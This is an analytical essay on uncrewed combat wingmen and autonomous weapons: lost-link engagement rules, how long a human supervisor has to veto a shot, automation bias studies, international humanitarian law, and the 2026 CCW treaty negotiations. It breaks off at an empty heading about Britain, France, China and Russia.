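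In its July statement, the Air Force said the operator keeps "command and control of the platform at all times". That is literally impossible once the aircraft has lost contact, but the Air Force can still make the narrower guarantee that the aircraft will not choose to use a weapon. The statement doesn't describe what a CCA will do if the link fails halfway through an engagement, so the designs below are only possibilities.

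| Rule after the link fails | What a person has chosen | What the software decides | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No target | How to survive and get home | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack a target that the pilot authorised earlier | A particular aircraft or flight | When to fire, and whether this is still the same target | Semi-autonomous, while the match is reliable |
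| Attack any target of a permitted class | A type of target, an area and a period | Which aircraft to attack | Autonomous, with senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies |

Holding fire is the easiest rule to explain and test, but it means a jammer could disarm a CCA without shooting it down. The aircraft could still carry its sensors forward, draw enemy missiles or fly back to where the link works. But it might have to let past an enemy fighter that will shoot at the F-22 a minute later, and anyone who supports an absolute rule has to accept that a pilot will sometimes die as a result.

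Acting on an earlier authorisation avoids some of that disadvantage. Suppose the pilot orders an attack on the leading enemy fighter and the link fails five seconds later. The wingman has tracked the fighter continuously and fires once the fighter is in range. A person selected that target before the link failed, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous, even without the 2012 directive's explicit rule on lost links.

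The authorisation becomes less reliable when the wingman loses sight of the target. If the fighter disappears for 20 seconds at 300 m/s, it could be anywhere within 6 km of its last position, in a circle of about 113 square kilometres. If other aircraft are scattered at random, with an average of one per 500 square kilometres, there is about a 20% chance that at least one is inside the circle. After 60 seconds the circle covers about 1,020 square kilometres and the chance is 87%. If another aircraft were inside the circle, the software would have to work out which one the pilot meant.

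The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous seems best placed at the point where the wingman loses the track and picks a similar aircraft, because it is then choosing a target itself instead of carrying out a person's choice, even if it does so to carry out the order. The directive doesn't explicitly put the boundary there, and a lawyer could argue that its allowance for a "specific target group" still covers any member of the original enemy flight. A cautious design would cancel the authorisation after a few seconds without a track. It would also set an overall time limit, because the pilot's reasons for the attack may no longer apply even while the track is good. If the enemy fighter turns for home or a ceasefire begins, the pilot can't recall a wingman that has stopped receiving messages.

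A commander might instead permit the wingman to attack a class of target, such as any fighter of a certain model inside a 50 km square for the next 20 minutes. The wingman is an autonomous weapon from the start, like the Harpy, because nobody has selected a particular aircraft. The exemption for supervised self-defence would not apply to a wingman that is out of contact, because nobody can supervise it.

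The danger of this third rule depends greatly on which square it covers. Over an enemy airfield, in a war that has closed the sky to civil traffic, almost every fighter of that model will be hostile. On the route friendly jets take home, perhaps damaged and with broken transponders, the same permission could repeat the Tornado accident, with no crew who might hesitate. When the 20 minutes run out, the wingman must stop, because without a link it can't request further input, the alternative the directive allows.

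A single CCA could probably switch between all three rules with a change of software, so the directive's focus on intended modes matters. If the Air Force included the third rule as an emergency setting, the aircraft would need a senior review before fielding, or a waiver, even if every squadron left the setting off in peacetime. The Air Force could not wait until the first day of heavy jamming to decide that it needed the mode, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review that day.

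### Australia's MQ-28 and Turkey's Kizilelma

Australia and Turkey each destroyed a flying target with a missile from an uncrewed jet before the United States had fired at a simulated one. Australia has been much clearer than Turkey about who made the decision to fire.

On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft built by Boeing, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Boeing (2025) says two crewed aircraft took part. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 in the air. An F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

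The attack was semi-autonomous by the American definitions, although Boeing calls it an "autonomous weapon engagement". People in other aircraft oversaw the identification and approved the attack, while the MQ-28's software flew the aircraft. Because the test involved a real target and ended with a hit, it is stronger evidence than the American launches that the whole process, from finding a target to hitting it, can work. It is weaker evidence about the MQ-28's ability to find targets, because the fighter found this one.

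Putting the decision aboard the E-7A is an alternative to the American plan. Its operator can see the surrounding airspace on a powerful radar and doesn't have to fly a fighter at the same time, so should be better placed to notice that a contact is friendly. But a large radar aircraft has to stay well away from enemy missiles, so the enemy has a longer link to jam. Australia has ordered six more MQ-28s in an operational version, though TWZ found it unclear when they would be ready for combat.

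Turkey's Kizilelma, made by Baykar, is further along. On 28 or 29 November 2025 (the published dates differ), it hit a jet-powered target with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile off the Black Sea coast. According to Janes, the Gökdoğan has its own radar seeker and can receive updates in flight, so it raises the same questions after launch as the AIM-120. In July 2026 the aircraft struck a naval target with a supersonic missile from more than 120 km away, according to Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026). The first three aircraft entered Turkish service on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. The Americans expect to field theirs several years later.

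Baykar says the Kizilelma's own radar designated the target in the air-to-air test. If so, the aircraft did more of the targeting itself than the MQ-28 had. But five Turkish F-16s took part in the test, and TWZ could not establish whether they supplied some of the targeting data, or whether people in the F-16s or on the ground were controlling the drone. In its summary of its weapon tests, Baykar does not identify who authorised the shots.

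Turkey may well require a person to approve each attack, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the Kizilelma selected its target on its own. But the published tests show only that the aircraft can hit what it fires at, not whether it would hold its fire if it lost the link to its operator.

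## How much control a supervisor has in the time available

A pilot can approve or stop a wingman's attack only if the link works and there is enough time. Armed forces rely on a human supervisor to approve weapon releases and to interrupt an automatic defence that has picked the wrong target. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, the supervisor must not only be formally in the loop but also follow and understand the system's behaviour as it happens, intervene if it fails and accept responsibility for the result. Following the system's behaviour, understanding it and intervening all take time.

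### When a veto is usable

A supervisor has a usable veto when

time until the action is irreversible > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time on the left starts when the supervisor could first see what the system is about to do. It ends when nobody can prevent the effect any longer, which may be well before the effect occurs. For a missile that accepts no abort command, this time ends at launch. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses the same interval as one part of a score for human control. The time to act, on the right, includes any delay before the order reaches the weapon.

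Designers who rely on the average response time will overestimate how often a supervisor can veto an action in time. Suppose a supervisor's response times are normally distributed, with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If 8 seconds are available, the veto will come too late half the time. Even with 10 seconds, it will come too late in about one case in six.

The figures in the table are illustrative. Those for flares and interceptors are based on the earlier examples of a missile fired from 3 km and a missile detected at 10 km.

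| Action | Time available | Time a person needs | Can a person control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing flares at a close missile | 2.5 s | 3 s | Not if the person has to judge the threat |
| Approving an interceptor, one attempt | 8.5 s | 7 s | Barely |
| Approving an interceptor, two attempts | 2.5 s | 7 s | No |
| Stopping an interceptor in flight | 1 to 5 s | 7 s | No |
| Approving a planned strike | An hour or more | 10 minutes | Yes, until release |

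The supervisor's lack of a veto matters little for flares but a great deal for an interceptor. If the designers want to allow two attempts at an interception, a person cannot approve the first shot in time or call it back.

Seven seconds may also be optimistic. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with software recommending one. Correct decisions took about 11 seconds. The students had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, which is more complicated than judging one incoming object, but they were at a desk and had no other tasks.

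*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, imagines a destroyer sailing past a Chinese outpost in peacetime with its Aegis system set to require an operator's permission to fire. The crew get less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles, too little time to give permission, and the missiles hit. Montgomery blames policy-makers for outdated assumptions about how much time people will have. The story is a good argument against requiring approval for this kind of shot, but the US directive doesn't require such approval. The ship was following peacetime practice, which has some logic because an accidental launch there could start a war.

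A planned strike leaves far more time. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes a hypothetical mission in which two F-35As lose most of their communications on the way to attack a hardened facility with cruise missiles. The pilots assess their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders, and decide to continue. After release, the missiles refine their own approach while the jets leave in radio silence. A missile takes 33 minutes to fly 500 km at 250 m/s. That is long enough for almost any decision, but the pilots can't use the time if they can't contact the missile.

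### One pilot and several aircraft

A pilot who has time for one decision may not have time for four. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of four wingmen sends one request a minute and each request needs 20 seconds of attention. That makes 4 × 20 = 80 seconds of work per minute. A pilot who spends 20 seconds on every request can answer three a minute, so the queue grows by one each minute. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting and a new one will wait 200 seconds. The pilot could keep up by spending only 15 seconds on each, but would then have no time to fly. If flying takes half the pilot's attention, 7.5 seconds remain per request.

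Halving the number of wingmen doesn't remove the delay, because requests don't arrive neatly spaced. Two wingmen create 40 seconds of work per minute, so the pilot is busy for a fraction ρ = 2/3 of the time. If requests arrive at random and each takes *s* = 20 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives

average wait = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ)) = 20 seconds

before the pilot even looks at a request.

The usual answer is to give the pilot fewer, larger decisions. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, DARPA began with at least one operator for every military drone. In its CODE programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, quotes DARPA's plan to divide air combat in a similar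 way, in which a person may choose the strategy and the targets while software handles the manoeuvring. The pilot then no longer has to answer requests about flying, but still has to answer those about whom to attack, which need the most care.

The strongest field evidence comes from a DARPA exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two trained commanders who took shifts directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through an urban training site. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and mostly launched parts of a prepared plan or ordered tactics such as surveying a building. Software could pick suitable robots, which then planned their own routes. An algorithm classified 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates as overload.

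Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, which seems fair for directing a search. But the sample was only two people. The "hostiles" in the exercise were printed tags that a robot could look up in a table, and nobody had to decide whether an uncertain contact was an airliner. The overall percentage also doesn't show whether the overload came at the most important moments.

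A sudden change in the number of aircraft may itself make supervision harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked the colour of the drone that had vanished. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After a small decrease, people rated their workload at least as high as when the number had stayed the same. This is weak evidence about CCA, because a real display could flag a missing drone automatically and a fighter pilot would have far fewer than 24. Still, a pilot who has just taken over a lost colleague's wingmen will probably struggle to judge whether to approve a shot.

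### Accepting bad advice

A supervisor can have enough time and still make a bad decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. One possible reason for such mistakes is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that the advice is wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how advice affects people's identification of aircraft. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those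 percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' 516 trials nearly match the total number of easier trials in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519), so the count seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. Distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot the plane down.

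Experts can also be misled by automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

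Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. A pilot has good reason to check but, like the radiologists, has seen the software get it right many times. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors from automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. As identification software improves, pilots could therefore find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

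### Taking over after long monitoring

People who have watched software work for half an hour can be slow to react when it fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic in three 30-minute sessions. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft that might get too close to each other and left the student to resolve the conflict. For the others, the software changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups.

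Students with the more automated version caught about as many of the conflicts the automation missed as the other students did, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). An air traffic controller often has 12 seconds to spare, but in the interception example that delay is longer than the 8.5 seconds available for the whole decision.

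When a student's workload rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. When fatigue rose one point, the odds fell by a factor of 1.4. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found no effect of workload, so these numbers are uncertain.

Fatigue can also make people worse at judging their own performance. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel who had trained to find threats in sonar images of the seabed. Over more than 24 hours awake, with software marking possible targets, their accuracy held up, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. A tired supervisor may still make decent decisions but become worse at knowing when to ask for a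 second opinion.

### What designers and trainers can do

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show the pilot how sure the software is. Tatasciore and colleagues told about half of their students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations that came with lower confidence and 64% of those that came with high confidence. In an older study they cite, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see the software's current confidence, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

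Showing the software's reasoning worked better, raising the students' acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91% and shortening their decisions by a second. Their rejection of wrong advice barely changed from about 73%. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, they also let the students choose when to see the reasoning. The students asked for it on only about four missions in ten, and their accuracy didn't improve. This is disappointing for weapons because explanations didn't reduce the error that kills friendly crews, which is accepting a wrong identification.

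Alerts that supervisors can feel might help them notice problems sooner. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones for hazards. They rated their own awareness higher when they had touch alerts, which did not add to their workload. These ratings don't show that anyone reacted sooner, but touch alerts would be easy to try in a cockpit where the pilot already has a lot to look at.

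The workload example shows the need to limit requests. If software combines four requests about one enemy formation into a single 30-second decision, the work falls from 80 seconds to 30. What happens to requests above the limit also matters.

 

The pilot keeps control if the wingman holds fire until the pilot is free, but if the wingman acts by default while the pilot is busy, the decision passes to the software.

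Approving areas and types of target in advance saves the most time, but the wingman then picks its own targets. The Fort Campbell exercise is fair evidence that people can direct many robots through plans.

The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets switched answers almost twice as often for a source described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. But the cadets weren't randomly assigned to military training, and the civilians took the test three years earlier, so training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Even a short briefing might help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants in a simulated diagnosis task followed fewer wrong recommendations after reading that AI can be biased and make mistakes, though such a warning would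 be harder to remember in combat.

An air force can also test whether its supervisors really check proposed attacks before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long approvals take, how often people reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong ones that testers have planted and blocked from taking effect. A squadron could do the same in a simulator. If pilots approved planted attacks on friendly jets as readily as attacks on enemies, the approval step would add delay without protecting friendly aircraft.

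### Formality or earlier control

Critics say that approval often becomes a formality. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, oversight fails when people have to act too fast, can't see the underlying data or work in an institution that rewards speed. The paper cites reports of officers taking as little as 20 seconds to approve the output of AI targeting systems, and using that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

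Israel used software called Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to approve a target was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any officer looked at a particular target. The final approval would then be less scandalous, but it would also be a weaker safeguard.

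Human approval can reduce errors even when it is imperfect. The software in the students' vehicle task was right 75% of the time. Students who saw its reasoning accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 73% of its wrong advice, so they were right in 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 ≈ 86.5% of cases. This cut the error rate from 25% to 13.5%. But the students had up to 25 seconds and all the information they needed, while a pilot may have less time and incomplete information.

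The main reply to the critics is that people can exercise control earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of direct supervision with that of command. Armies already largely work this way. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes how commanders use established procedures to define objectives, targets, restrictions and rules of engagement in advance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) notes growing international agreement that judgment before deployment can count, but argues that some minimum of human agency must remain.

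An advantage of earlier control is that a commander with an hour, a map and a legal adviser can examine an area much more carefully than a pilot can examine a contact in 20 seconds. But the commander has to predict who will be there. If an unexpected friendly or civilian aircraft enters a block of airspace once every five hours on average, there is about a 6% chance that at least one will enter during a 20-minute permission to fire, and a 63% chance during a five-hour permission.

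Advance approval therefore suits an interceptor better than a wingman looking for enemy fighters. Designers can describe an incoming missile fairly precisely by its speed, size and course, and the crew can switch the interceptor system on only when they expect an attack. A person with 2.5 seconds to decide could add very little. The wingman, however, may meet a friendly jet that has changed its route since the briefing, and a pilot with even 20 seconds to decide might have heard about the change on the radio.

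Commanders can use more than one kind of control. In the strike that Visser describes, the pilots check the software's changes against the commander's intent and the limits from their briefing before they release the missiles. Checking a change against a known limit should take much less time than judging a target from scratch.

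## Limits from outside the armed forces: law, treaty talks and suppliers' terms

The law of war governs what any aircraft may attack, so commanders can't set limits in advance however they like. Governments have also argued for more than a decade about adding a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 a private company that sold AI to the Pentagon tried to restrict how the Pentagon used it.

### Defence counts as attack

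The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts that many of its rules bind every state as customary law. Under the protocol, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even if its purpose is defensive. Launching a missile to save a fighter is therefore legally an attack, subject to the same rules as any other. These rules hardly apply to flares and evasive turns, which aren't violent, and the same is usually true of jamming.

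The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, applies the rules to weapons that choose their own targets in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Four matter most for aircraft:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They must not aim at civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
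- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- **Legal review.** A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

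These limits do little to protect friendly crews. The rules mostly protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight, so preventing another accident like the Tornado's depends largely on each force's own safety procedures.

### A missile and a van

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. Objects such as missiles, military radars, tanks, warships and fighter jets normally meet this test by their nature. Others, such as a hotel full of troops, meet it only because of their use, location or purpose.

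Few targets are legally simpler than an incoming missile. It has no civilian use and nobody on board, and neither fact will change before the interceptor arrives. The military advantage of destroying it is obvious. The remaining questions are whether the object really is a missile and who is underneath. Debris is unlikely to hurt civilians over the open sea. Over a city, a commander has to take that risk into account, although the missile could also hurt people on the ground if it isn't intercepted.

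Even software that recognises every shape correctly can attack a vehicle unlawfully. Suppose an army requisitions a civilian van to carry soldiers for 2 of the 10 hours that an autonomous weapon spends searching a road. If the weapon finds the van at a random moment, there is an 80% chance that the van is in civilian use, which would make an attack unlawful. A better camera wouldn't help, because the van looks the same all day. The ICRC describes a weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers drive and finds civilians fleeing in similar ones.

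People are harder still, because a soldier can become protected within seconds. Someone laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like someone about to shoulder it. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

A crewed fighter is an intermediate case. It is military by nature and civilians seldom fly one, so recognising the type is strong evidence that it is a lawful target. But the law protects a pilot who has ejected and is coming down by parachute, and software that matches aircraft shapes would need another way to avoid attacking that person.

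### Judging every shot in advance

When someone switches on an autonomous weapon, nobody knows exactly what it will hit, where or when. The ICRC argues that each engagement is an attack that begins at activation, since that is the last moment a person can assess it. On this view, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area it covers and for as long as it is active. States disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC's view has a precedent in a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

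On this view, a pilot who sets an interceptor to automatic makes the legal decision at that moment, much as the F-35 pilot decided about the flares an hour in advance. If the interceptor is on for ten minutes over empty sea, the pilot can foresee nearly everything it might shoot at. The decision is harder with a Harpy that circles for nine hours. The radars it attacks are military by nature, but whether a strike is proportionate depends on who is near the radar hours later.

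If the drones belong to a larger attack on an air-defence network, the commander may judge each radar's military value in light of the whole attack. Britain, France and the United States are among the states that assess military advantage this way. The commander still has to weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and estimate that harm for places that nobody has chosen yet.

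The duty to take precautions could also restrict automatic fire. The ICRC holds that attackers can't excuse a missing precaution by saying their weapon was too fast for it, if another feasible weapon or method would have let a person step in and spare civilians. In the earlier interception example, the pilot has 8.5 seconds to decide if the system fires once, but only 2.5 if it keeps time for a second attempt. Near a busy airliner route, a commander might have to choose the single shot with a person's approval and accept a greater chance that the missile gets through. But what counts as feasible depends partly on military considerations, so the law would be unlikely to require a crew to give up their best chance of survival because of a remote risk to somebody else.

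Legal reviewers have to predict how a weapon will behave in normal use. The ICRC therefore thinks that a weapon whose machine learning changes its behaviour after activation would probably be unlawful in itself, because nobody could reliably direct it at a particular target. Retraining on the ground is less of a problem, but the state must repeat the review if the new version selects or engages targets differently. During Have Remy, engineers sent corrections to the jet within hours. If software that selected targets changed that often, reviewers would have to assess each change within hours or agree beforehand which changes don't affect targeting.

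### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC has called for a new treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021, because states disagree about what the existing rules require of them. The treaty it proposes would ban autonomous weapons whose workings and effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC (2026) wrote in an advocacy paper that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

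All other autonomous weapons would face limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Their users would have to restrict how long they operate, over what area, and how many times they engage.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

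The ICRC doesn't go through an aircraft's equipment item by item, so most of the answers below are inferences from its proposal.

| What the software does | Under the ICRC's proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releases flares or flies an evasive turn | Unaffected | It applies no force to a target |
| Jams a radar | Probably unaffected | It disrupts the radar without violence |
| Shoots down missiles, with a supervisor | Lawful within the limits | A missile is military by nature |
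| Does the same to protect an uncrewed aircraft | Lawful within the limits | What the weapon protects makes no difference |
| Hunts for enemy radars | Lawful for a limited time, where there are no civilians | A military radar is military by nature |
| Attacks any enemy fighter in a set area | Possibly lawful within the limits | A fighter is military by nature, even with a pilot inside |
| Searches a road for trucks that carry soldiers | Unlawful | The trucks are military only by use |
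| Picks out individual soldiers | Unlawful | It targets people directly |

The proposed ban would not cover a weapon whose software chooses to attack crewed enemy fighters, because the ban concerns weapons that target people and this weapon targets aircraft. The landmine treaty makes the same distinction, banning mines that a person sets off but allowing anti-vehicle mines, which can kill everyone in the vehicle. The US exemption for weapons that attack "materiel targets" has the same gap, though the ICRC would add limits on time, place and number of shots.

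The proposal's condition that no civilians be present is awkward for aircraft defences. An aircraft at 30,000 feet may have a town beneath it, and the proposal doesn't define "present" for a weapon in the air. A strict reading would forbid an automatic shot at the shoulder-fired missile that hit the engine of a C-17 leaving Baghdad in 2003. Flares and lasers that confuse the missile's seeker would still be available, but they sometimes fail. A workable treaty would probably need to define the danger area as the airspace around the shot and the ground where debris could fall.

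The ICRC proposal is in one respect more lenient on supervision than the American exemption. Under the US directive, a pilot with less than three seconds to intervene might not qualify as a supervisor. The ICRC would accept the interceptor without a supervisor if supervision wasn't feasible and the interceptor self-destructed after a miss.

Predictability is also a limited safeguard. In 2003, Patriot used fixed criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, and anyone who had read them could have predicted that a descending Tornado would meet them. The ICRC wants users to understand the risk of error, but this helps only if someone checks for such errors. Its proposed ban would remove weapons whose errors nobody can foresee, but testers would still have to find errors like Patriot's.

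The ICRC argues that these limits match what armed forces already do. Most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships, usually away from civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. It also points out that earlier treaties did not ban related equipment. States banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before anyone had fielded them, but lasers for use against equipment remain lawful, including those that aircraft use against missiles. The argument for acting before autonomous anti-personnel weapons exist is weaker if the account of drones killing two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 is right.

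### The draft text

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, worked on a "rolling text" that could become a new protocol.

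A disputed exception in the draft discussed in January 2026 would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and "the development of countermeasures", which here meant ways to defeat those weapons rather than flares and jammers. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the chair had borrowed the idea from the treaty on cluster munitions. Critics replied that the cluster munitions treaty also requires states to report what they keep, and that the new text would let states hold weapons the law of war already forbids. The exception would help an air force test its defences against prohibited weapons, but it wouldn't let the air force use those weapons in self-defence.

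Delegations disagreed more over the term "human control". In March, the American delegation rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Some delegations objected that the law of war doesn't contain the idea of human control. Pakistan answered that a safeguard should be judged by whether it met present needs, not by whether the words had appeared before. Many delegations thought the American phrase too weak, which is a reasonable objection because an operator can exercise good faith and care over a weapon that nobody can stop. During that week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70.

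According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It required human judgement and control, with specific measures to put this into practice, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. It did not ban anti-personnel weapons, and it also dropped an earlier version's rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

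Dropping the limit would make almost no difference to an aircraft's missile defences, because a missile passes the test anyway. It would matter a great deal for the van, because a state could then argue that an autonomous weapon may search a road for vehicles in military use, as long as commanders took enough care beforehand.

The ICRC's account of the draft mentions no separate exception for defensive systems, so an automatic interceptor would presumably have to meet the same requirements as any other autonomous weapon. A supervised interceptor with well-tested criteria probably would meet them, so the lack of an exception may not have constrained air forces much.

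The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The text disappointed supporters of a treaty, but they still wanted to use it. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

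### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

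Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. Løvold wants binding rules and is scathing about the result, but the sequence is informative:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
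3. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed able to explain.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

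The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" after ten years of discussion, and the group must at least produce a text. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Any government can still block the result in 2028, so Thöni's assessment depends on Russia and the United States changing their positions.

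Support for a binding instrument is broad but hard to count. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states at the conference that backed one or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had put the number of states that had ever expressed support at 130. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, the First Committee approved a resolution on these weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, though the United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but the change in the US position helps explain what happened in Geneva.

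Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must now seek them outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. CCW members tightened their protocol on mines in 1996, but most states still thought it too weak, and a separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims has since fallen greatly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise software that targets people, but it would not directly bind the countries with the largest air forces.

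### Britain, France, China and Russia

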